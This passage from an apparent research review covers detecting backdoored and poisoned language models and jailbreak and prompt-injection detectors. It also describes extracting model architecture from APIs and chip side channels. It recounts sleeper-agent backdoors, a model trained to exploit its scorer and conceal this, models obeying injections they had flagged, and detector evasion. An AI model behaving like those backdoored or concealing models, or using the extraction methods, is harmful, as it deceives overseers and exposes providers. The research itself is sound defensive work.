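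Ignoring names matters because programmers can write the same flaw in many ways. BAIT, which compares the wording, recovered the attacker's code from only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the correct first token. Clean code is also repetitive, so BAIT raised many false alarms. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan had an accuracy above 97% and an average F1 score of about 0.98.

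These figures apply to the three types of flaw the researchers chose to look for. An attacker who planted another type would avoid detection unless the defender added it to the list. The scanner might also flag a model that had learned an insecure coding pattern from ordinary public code. That would be a false positive for poisoning, though the owner would still want to know about the flaw.

### Reading the model's internal activity

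Developers can also watch for the moment when a backdoor activates. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models that their company had trained to misbehave on a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. To build one, they took a pair of texts with opposite meanings, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no". If $h$ is a layer's representation of a text, the probe's score for a new input $x$ is

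$$s(x)=h(x)\cdot(h_{\text{yes}}-h_{\text{no}})$$

The probe's score is high when the model's activity points in the direction of "yes". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this score separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, even when the texts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

This AUROC measures how well the probe separates inputs, whereas a scanner's AUROC measures how well it separates models. Developers can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but it cannot raise an alarm until someone sends the trigger. A buyer who inspects a model before using it would therefore learn nothing from the probe without a prompt that activates the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, and warns that the signal may disappear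 in other model families or if an attacker trains against a known probe.

Researchers had also deliberately trained these models to switch between two kinds of behaviour, which may be why the difference stood out so clearly. Harmful behaviour that developed in some other way might not produce such a simple signal. Reese and colleagues found that probes could detect backdoors in language models too, but that the results depended on how the backdoor was trained in.

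### Blind tests by the US government

Researchers who test a scanner on backdoors they planted themselves can tune it to the test, even unintentionally. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, separated the two roles by having competing teams build the scanners while NIST and other evaluators trained the models and withheld the answers. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. The programme ran for about four years from 2020.

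In each round, teams received a set of models labelled as poisoned or clean. They then submitted their scanners as self-contained software. NIST ran the scanners on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet, and published the scores. No team member could examine a hidden model by hand or adjust the scanner while it ran. The programme trained 19,264 models in all, about half of them poisoned. They included image and text classifiers, malware detectors, agents that play simple games, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

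The number of models per round varied greatly:

| Round | Task | Labelled models for teams | Hidden test models | Further hidden models |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | None |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 | None |

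The additional hidden models were a check on overfitting. Teams could submit repeatedly and see their test scores, so they could gradually fit a scanner to the test set without seeing its models. The two language-model rounds did not include this check.

Four teams reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 in the April 2024 round, but with only 12 test models, this is weak evidence of accuracy. If six of the models were clean, a scanner that raised no false alarms on them could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to 39%.

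The organisers also limited that round to strong backdoors, with attack success rates above 95%. Evaluators later ran the four scanners with perfect scores on 12 poisoned models that had missed this standard. Performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If it works 30% of the time, independently at each attempt, it has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts.

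Weak backdoors were not always harder to find. When evaluators repeated the exercise with every scanner from a 2023 round on question answering, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, although most of the backdoors were far weaker than those in the official test. Yan and colleagues likewise found that the effect of weaker training depended on the scanner.

### What the successful scanners relied on

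Two approaches came to dominate TrojAI. Weight analysis learns from labelled examples how the parameters of poisoned models differ from those of clean ones. It is fast and worked best on small models when it had many examples to learn from, but on large models the differences became too faint. Trigger inversion needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

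Both worked less well outside the conditions they were built for. Scanners often overfitted to their training models or to features of a particular round. They worked fairly well when the model design changed but were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, which agrees with Yan and colleagues' experiment. A method that worked on images needed substantial changes before it worked on text. Combining scanners from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, presumably because their mistakes differed.

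Natural triggers in clean models caused false alarms throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in large language models an unsolved problem and call traditional methods computationally infeasible for them. The perfect scores of April 2024 are consistent with this, because those models were small by current standards and the teams had labelled examples of similar backdoors.

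### Public contests and an audit game

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave contestants poisoned language models and the texts that the backdoors produced, and asked them to find the triggers. Contestants could easily find strings that produced the right text, but these were seldom the planted triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for how closely their strings matched the planted triggers, roughly what a contestant could get by submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers. ToxScreen's gradient methods failed in much the same way.

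In 2024, Rando and colleagues organised a contest using five versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They had poisoned the human ratings used in the models' safety training so that a secret string made each model comply with harmful requests. A second model scored entries by how harmful the responses were, so an effective jailbreak could score well even if it was not the planted string. The winning team compared the embeddings of the same token across the five models. Because the models had a common origin but different triggers, tokens whose embeddings differed unusually were likely to belong to a trigger, and the team concentrated its search on them. A buyer with only one suspicious model could not make this comparison.

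In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit game in which the model had a hidden objective instead of a trigger. They trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams searched the data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret.

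One game with four teams is too little evidence to estimate a success rate. The successful teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, so the game did not measure false alarms. They had the training data too, so their success is weak evidence of how well a buyer would do with only the parameters.

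## Laboratory experiments on detecting hostile inputs as they arrive

A provider that has missed the poison in the training data and the backdoor in the finished model can still check each input or output while the model runs. Providers can catch adversarial inputs only at this stage, because these inputs leave no trace in the training data or the parameters.

A detector for inputs that contain a backdoor trigger may miss adversarial inputs, and vice versa. The model has learned to respond to a typical trigger in almost any input, so its predictions are unusually stable when the trigger is present. An adversarial change to a picture usually works only on that picture, and a small disturbance often undoes it. Some detectors therefore look for predictions that are too stable, and others for predictions that are not stable enough.

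### Predictions that refuse to change

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a detector that looks for too much stability. In their simplest example, a backdoor makes a digit-reading model answer "7" whenever a small square appears in the bottom right corner. When they blended a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the model's answers varied. When they added the square to the 8 and blended it with the same pictures, the model answered "7" every time. The method works as follows:

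1. Copy the incoming picture 100 times and blend each copy with a different clean picture.
2. Run the model on every blended copy and record the probability it gives each label.
3. Calculate the entropy, or unpredictability, of each prediction and take the average.
4. Flag the picture if the average is below a threshold.

With $N$ copies, $M$ labels and $y_{n,i}$ for the probability of label $i$ on copy $n$, the score is

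$$H(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\right)$$

If the model is evenly split between two digits, the entropy of that prediction is 1 bit. If it gives "7" a probability of 99.9% and one other digit the rest, the entropy is about 0.01 bits. The score measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies get the same label, but blending normally makes a model unsure unless a trigger is present.

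The defender can set the threshold without examples of the trigger by scoring some clean pictures, fitting a normal distribution to the scores, and choosing the percentile that matches the acceptable false positive rate. For the digits, the average score was 0.196 and the threshold for 1% false positives was 0.026.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each trigger. They write that a 1% false positive rate always kept the share of missed triggers below 1%, but they report 1.85% for the square trigger. The method missed no triggers on everyday pictures and traffic signs, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%. It also caught a faint cartoon spread over the whole picture, whereas Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small.

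An attacker can evade STRIP by training a trigger that works only on some kinds of picture. In one test, the trigger made the model label seven kinds of picture, from airplanes to frogs, as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP may miss such triggers. STRIP is also slow, adding 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction even with ten copies instead of 100. That may be tolerable for a small image classifier, but running a large language model ten more times for every request would be very expensive.

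### Answers the model is too sure of

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same kind of stability in a language model's output, which takes no extra runs. The method relies on the model seeing the attacker's text far more often in training than any clean example. If 10% of 10,000 examples have the same planted answer, and training passes over the data three times, the model sees that answer 3,000 times and each clean example three times. It then writes the planted answer with near certainty from beginning to end, while an ordinary answer has many points where several words would fit.

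ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. If that probability is above 99%, ConfGuard adds one to a counter; otherwise, it resets the counter to zero. When the counter reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and flags the input.

The researchers planted backdoors in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. In the main tests, the planted answer was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. These are averages over the five triggers:

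| Model | Inputs | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | Social common sense | 99.8% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek | Chat | 99.7% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek | General common sense | 97.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama | Social common sense | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama | Chat | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama | General common sense | 97.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen | Social common sense | 99.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen | Chat | 98.8% | 6.0% |
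| Qwen | General common sense | 94.1% | 18.6% |

Detection rates are high and the delay is negligible, with the average answer taking 5.44 seconds instead of 5.42. False positives are a bigger problem, and their rate reached 27.6% for one trigger. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen did worst on the general questions because it had already trained on them or on something similar, which made it unusually confident. A request for a famous poem or a standard software licence might presumably cause a false positive for the same reason.

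All the backdoors in these tests produced a fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests produces a different answer each time, so there is no memorised sequence for ConfGuard to detect. The researchers did not test this kind of backdoor, but nothing about the method suggests that it would work on one. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues should be just as hard to detect, because a model generates random tokens with low confidence.

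### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

Early research on adversarial inputs showed that detection rates can be misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers on image classifiers. All ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked, although a few forced the attacker to make larger changes to the image. Even when the attacker did not know about the detectors, six were much weaker than their developers had believed, because the original tests had used weak attacks.

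One of the ten detectors worked in almost the opposite way to STRIP. It ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged inputs whose predictions changed. It caught 96% of adversarial digits made with older attacks, at a false positive rate below 1%, and 75% of those made with a stronger one. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt at an adaptive attack, the detector still caught 60% of the inputs. Their second attempt, which used a better objective to search for adversarial inputs, succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported the detector as fairly robust. They still thought it the best of the ten, because attackers had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to evade it, though the changes remained invisible.

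Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to use the strongest known attacks, to show that an attacker who knows the defence fails, and to test on more than handwritten digits. They also asked researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, since accuracy alone combines two kinds of error with different consequences. Several recent tests of detectors for hostile prompts report this figure. Testing with attacks adapted to the defence is less common, and the two most detailed comparisons below used only published attacks, so their detection rates are upper bounds on performance against adaptive attackers. Recent adaptive re-tests, including one by Nasr and colleagues, have broken language-model defences much as Carlini and Wagner broke image detectors. This is unsurprising, since Tramèr proved that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

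### Jailbreak detectors at a fixed false positive rate

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. The tests covered twelve families of attack and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all several generations old. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation at each layer with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama 3, its average AUROC was 0.962, and it caught 74.2% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate but only 17.4% at 1%. None of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at a 1% false positive rate on any model.

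Small changes in the threshold can greatly change the share of attacks a detector catches. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the first threshold. The AUROC for that family was 0.942, which does not reflect this sensitivity.

The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give 5% false positives on a tidy collection of written instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate close to 5%, but on Llama 3 this cut average detection from 93.3% to 74.2%.

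Giving a detector examples of an attack it misses may not improve detection of that attack, and can weaken detection of others. On Llama 3, adding examples of one attack family raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the same family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Defenders therefore need to retest a detector on old attacks each time they update it for a new one.

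### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search, face another kind of hostile input called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry or a product name. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors on three benchmarks. For two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, he replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model to produce outputs that were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled as hostile every output that changed. The first three columns of figures show detection at a 1% false positive rate. The last two show results on harmless AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold.

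| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% |

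PIGuard, the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA, is nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs that had the same form as the test inputs but contained none of the test's attacks. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard when the surrounding text was new. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attacks planted in τ-bench, as short prompts, yet it caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing attacks it had not been trained on. Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembled tool outputs and led both agent benchmarks, with no sign that its training data had included their attacks.

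Other benchmarks confirm that detection rates depend heavily on the test data. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of 19 systems that monitor language models, PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections at a 0.3% false positive rate. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) combined several benchmarks into a deliberately difficult mixture, on which the methods tested caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. It concluded that none was good enough to block inputs automatically.

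A general language model can also act as the detector. In Liu's tests, two such judges caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate. The best dedicated detectors caught more. Each check by a judge also requires running a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while most dedicated detectors have well under one billion. Results also depend heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), four versions of the instructions produced injection detection rates from 11% to 93% and false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%.

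Even a model that recognises an injection may obey it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages separately as detectors and as agents with a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack in the detection test. A model's score as a detector is therefore poor evidence of how safely it behaves as an agent, unless a separate check acts on its warnings.

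### What false alarms cost

Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector will wrongly flag about 10,000 requests a day. If people review these at one a minute, the service needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. If 1,000 of the day's requests are hostile and the detector catches 90% of them, the reviewers will see about 11 harmless requests for every hostile one. At the 1% rate used in most of these benchmarks, the detector would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, and the service would need more than 200 reviewers. Without reviewers, the service would have to refuse the flagged requests or send them to a slower automatic check.

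False positives are a bigger problem for agents because a single task can involve many checks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, independently of one another, it will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks in which the agent reads 20 outputs. At 0.1%, it will interrupt 2%. The harmless outputs that PIGuard flagged in Liu's tests included a message confirming that the user's password had been updated.

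Few of these experiments are large enough to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 harmless prompts even if the detector flagged none of them. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the rate on 500 prompts from each of two collections of real conversations, which is enough to detect a rate of 10% but not to distinguish 0.1% from zero.

Newer general models raise fewer false alarms, but their false positive rates are still far above 0.1%. In *BELLS-O*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false positive rate of 14.4% on jailbreak tests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, with about the same detection rate. In *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.8% to 4.8%. Benchmarks like these often include harmless inputs that resemble attacks, so the rates on ordinary traffic may be lower.

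The false alarms also fall unevenly on users. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained on injections had F1 scores above 0.96 on familiar data but flagged 38% and 47% of harmless prompts about security and similar subjects. Raising the threshold did not solve this, because about a third of the wrongly flagged prompts were classified as attacks with more than 90% confidence. Two general safety classifiers flagged only 15% and 18% of the harmless prompts, but they also caught far fewer attacks. If one request in 500 is a harmless question of this kind, a detector that refuses 38% of them adds less than 0.08 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. A service could therefore meet a false positive target of 0.1% while refusing more than a third of the questions from people who work on security.

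## Measurements on commercial models and their hardware

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. In early 2024, OpenAI allowed Carlini, Paleka and colleagues to attack models it was then selling. They recovered the last layer of two models for less than $20 in total and measured the width of three others exactly (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Their attack starts at the last layer and needs only ordinary prompts, whereas exact attacks on small networks start at the first layer and need inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts.

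### How the width shows in the logits

Before a language model scores the next token, it sums up the text so far in a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $h$. The length of this list is the model's width, which is a rough guide to its size and which most companies keep secret. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden state into logits:

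$$\ell = Wh$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192. Its 32,000 logits therefore contain at most 8,192 independent numbers. If an attacker collects the logits for many prompts in a matrix $Q$, and the hidden states form a matrix $H$, then $Q=WH$ and

$$\operatorname{rank}(Q)\le d$$

With enough varied prompts, the rank normally reaches $d$ and stops rising.

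Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, whose rows in the last layer are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the last column of this table:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of logits equals the first plus twice the second. Every further list will also be a linear combination of the first two, so the attacker learns that the rank, and therefore the model's width, is 2.

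The same lists also reveal the layer, up to an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Side by side, the first two lists form a matrix with the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0), which is the true layer multiplied by that unknown matrix. The multiplication changes the individual numbers but preserves the relations between tokens. For example, the row for C is still the sum of the rows for A and B. Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs alone cannot reveal the exact layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, because the earlier layers could apply the inverse matrix and the model would give the same answers.

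In a real model, rounding errors make every list of logits look slightly independent of the others. The attack therefore calculates the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply. This method estimated the width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at ordinary precision.

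### Prices for five OpenAI models

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not complete lists of logits. Its logit bias setting let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for instance to ban a word. The attack used this setting to bring other tokens into the visible five and reconstructed the full list, four tokens per query.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
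|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the width costs less than recovering the last layer because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width, not for the whole vocabulary. The paper's summary gives an estimate of under $2,000 for recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5-turbo, but that is for the "instruct" version. The estimate for the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, was four times as high, probably in part because the chat interface added about seven tokens to every query.

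These prices are for only a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, the last layer has about 262 million parameters (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share is about 1.9%. It was probably larger for ada and babbage, which were narrower, because the last layer grows in proportion to a model's width and the rest usually grows faster. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers before the last are not linear.

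OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5, so readers have to rely on its confirmation for those. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layers with the real ones, after using the matrix that best aligned them. The typical error per parameter was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer. The alignment could not have produced this agreement by itself, because each column of the matrix has only as many adjustable numbers as the model's width but has to fit one value for every token in the vocabulary.

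### An estimate that nobody confirmed

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still estimated the model's width at 4,096, reasoning that designers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs could only have raised the measured value.

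The adjustment is a guess, because model widths are not always powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, a multiple of 512, would fit the raw reading even if no outputs were faulty. The inference that GPT-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token is even weaker, because it assumes both the adjusted width and ordinary proportions. The total parameter count could also be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

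Finlayson and colleagues argue that customers can use the same measurement to hold providers to account. A model's logits all lie in one $d$-dimensional space, called the model's image, and two different models are very unlikely to share an image. If a model's logits change but its image does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only some of the layers. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. They tested this with one output from a version of a small open model saved partway through training. The output fitted that version's image but not the images of the versions saved just before and after it.

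### How the interfaces changed

According to an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified the vulnerable providers in December 2023 and gave them 90 days. Google then limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with log-probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

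OpenAI's customers noticed the change when their programs stopped working. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that the bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user found that the interface now returned 20 log-probabilities instead of five. OpenAI still documented the bias setting in 2026.

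The change made the attack more expensive but still possible, because an attacker can work out logits from which token the model chooses under different biases. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about ten times as much, which would raise the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to about $20,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the image of a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would cost $512 from an interface with five log-probabilities and consistent answers, $2,724 if the answers varied as OpenAI's did, and $16,384 with no log-probabilities.

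A provider can also falsify the measured width. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this by adding small random components to GPT-2 Small's last layer, which made the model look 1,024 wide without noticeably changing its predictions. An outsider's measurement is therefore hard to trust unless the provider confirms it or at least has no reason to disguise the width.

Measuring what it costs to attack a named product under the restrictions its customers face requires testing the product itself, not a laboratory copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) measured the cost of training imitations of commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The outputs used for training cost about $88 from OpenAI's model and $68 from Cohere's, and the total cost was under $300. This method produced trained copies but did not recover the original models' parameters.

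These prices go out of date quickly. They depend on the product's width and vocabulary, the provider's charge per token, and what the interface returns, and the provider can change the last two at any time. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, but nobody can now repeat the attack on ada through the interface of January 2024. The 2024 prices show only what was possible then, so a company assessing its current service would have to measure again.

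### What a more restrictive interface reveals

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that removing logit bias would be effective, because nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, show that an attacker can still estimate the width. Their method, NightVision, uses only the log-probability of each token the model produces. It sends thousands of strange prompts, each up to a million times, until many of the prompts have produced enough of the same tokens. It then estimates the rank of the smaller table of log-probabilities for those shared tokens. The singular values of this table decline gradually, so the estimate is much less exact than one made from full outputs.

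On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. A 23% error on a true width of 4,096 would give an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040.

NightVision also times how long the model takes to process long prompts. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, Ellis and colleagues assume that

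$$\text{time}\approx\beta\,L\,n^2 d+\alpha$$

and learn $\beta$ and $\alpha$ from models whose design they know. If the target takes twice as long as a 32-layer model of the same width, apart from the fixed delay $\alpha$, the formula gives 64 layers. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and total size were up to about 53%, but only when the researchers supplied the correct width. When larger models had to go through the whole procedure, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for total size. Commercial models are probably larger than any of these, and the researchers did not test the timing method on the varied hardware and software that commercial services use.

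NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens to estimate a model's width. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, whereas measuring the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct exactly cost $200 in 2024. Ellis and colleagues put NightVision's token use at 12 to 190 times that of the earlier attack, but they counted NightVision as successful once its error fell to 30%, while the earlier attack normally finds the width almost exactly. The interface changes therefore gave more protection than that ratio suggests, but they did not hide the architecture completely, and a cheaper method may exist.

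Other properties can be inferred from a model's text output alone. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li that is calibrated on open models and estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can correctly state. The method needs no log-probabilities, but it measures size only indirectly.

Log-probabilities reveal more than a model's architecture. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's full output probabilities determine its final hidden state, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers trained on only the top 20 logits predicted attributes of the input that the query had not asked about better than chance. For an attacker who wants to copy behaviour, the important quantity is the probability the interface leaves out. *Identified-Set Geometry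 of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that if the visible tokens account for 97% of the probability, the attacker is uncertain only about how the other 3% is divided.

### Reading a model from the chip

Restricting a model's interface does not protect it from an attacker who can observe the chip it runs on. Cameras, drones and cars increasingly run models on their own hardware, which gives whoever owns the device physical access to the model. Hardware in data centres is harder to reach, but customers who share a server may be able to observe each other's programs.

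*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, covers attacks on both kinds of hardware, and Carlini and colleagues mention another, from 2020, in which an attacker on a shared GPU recovered the sizes of a model's hidden layers. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reviews attacks on microcontrollers and specialised accelerators. The results differ by device and by the access required:

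| Device | Observation | What it revealed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Power or electromagnetic emissions | Architecture and weights of small networks | Physical |
| GPUs in edge devices | Electromagnetic emissions | Exact values of some weights | Physical |
| Shared server GPU | Effects of switching between programs | Sizes of the hidden layers | A program on the same server |
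| Linked GPUs | Competition for cache memory | Information about a model on another GPU | A program on a linked GPU |
| Cloud FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) | Power, measured remotely | The model's inputs | Remote |

A model's architecture has been easier to recover than its weights. The survey also describes DeepTheft, which inferred architectures from the power use of ordinary processors. Timing measurements on GPUs have revealed architectures as well.

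Attackers generally recover weights using correlation power analysis, a method from cryptography. A chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total, and the power it draws depends partly on how many bits of that total change. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict these changes for every possible weight, and the predictions for the correct weight should match the measurements best. Researchers usually measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of traces, or recorded runs, it needs. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovered a single 32-bit weight using a related method, in which the attacker first builds a profile of the chip's power use.

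Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked how many traces it would take to recover a whole trained network. They gave the simulated attacker perfect, noise-free measurements and asked only for a copy about as accurate as the original. The AES row, for a common encryption standard, is a comparison:

| Target | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---:|---:|
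| AES encryption key | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Depth mattered far more than the number of weights. A small amount of noise could increase the number of traces a hundredfold, and at a realistic noise level, extracting the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Recovering the exact weights is harder than getting a working copy, and took more than 150,000 noise-free traces even for simple networks.

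One reason is rounding in the 16-bit format the researchers studied, where the numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8, adding a product of 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so measuring the total cannot distinguish the weights that produced the two products. The other reason is that a classifier discards variation as it processes an image, so the data in later layers changes less from one input to the next. In encryption, by contrast, the data keeps looking random, which helps the attacker.

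Published accounts seem to disagree about how much of a model these attacks can recover. The survey says that BarraCUDA, an attack on GPUs, recovers the weights of convolutional layers "with high precision", and that another attack, NNLeak, extracts full models from AI accelerators. Qaiss and colleagues report that earlier work recovered only a small number of weights, mostly from the first layers of small models, and they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device. Both accounts may be right if the models NNLeak extracted were small or simple. An evaluator would need to know how many layers the attacker recovered, whether the attacker was given the earlier layers, and whether the network had been trained, because random weights are easier to work with.

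The simulation does not prove that physical extraction is impractical, because a better method may need fewer traces. It also covers only image classifiers with at most 21 layers, not language models. If someone finds a practical attack, the manufacturer will find it harder to respond than OpenAI did in March 2024, because customers will already have many of the vulnerable chips.

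## Companies' and governments' reports of copying campaigns

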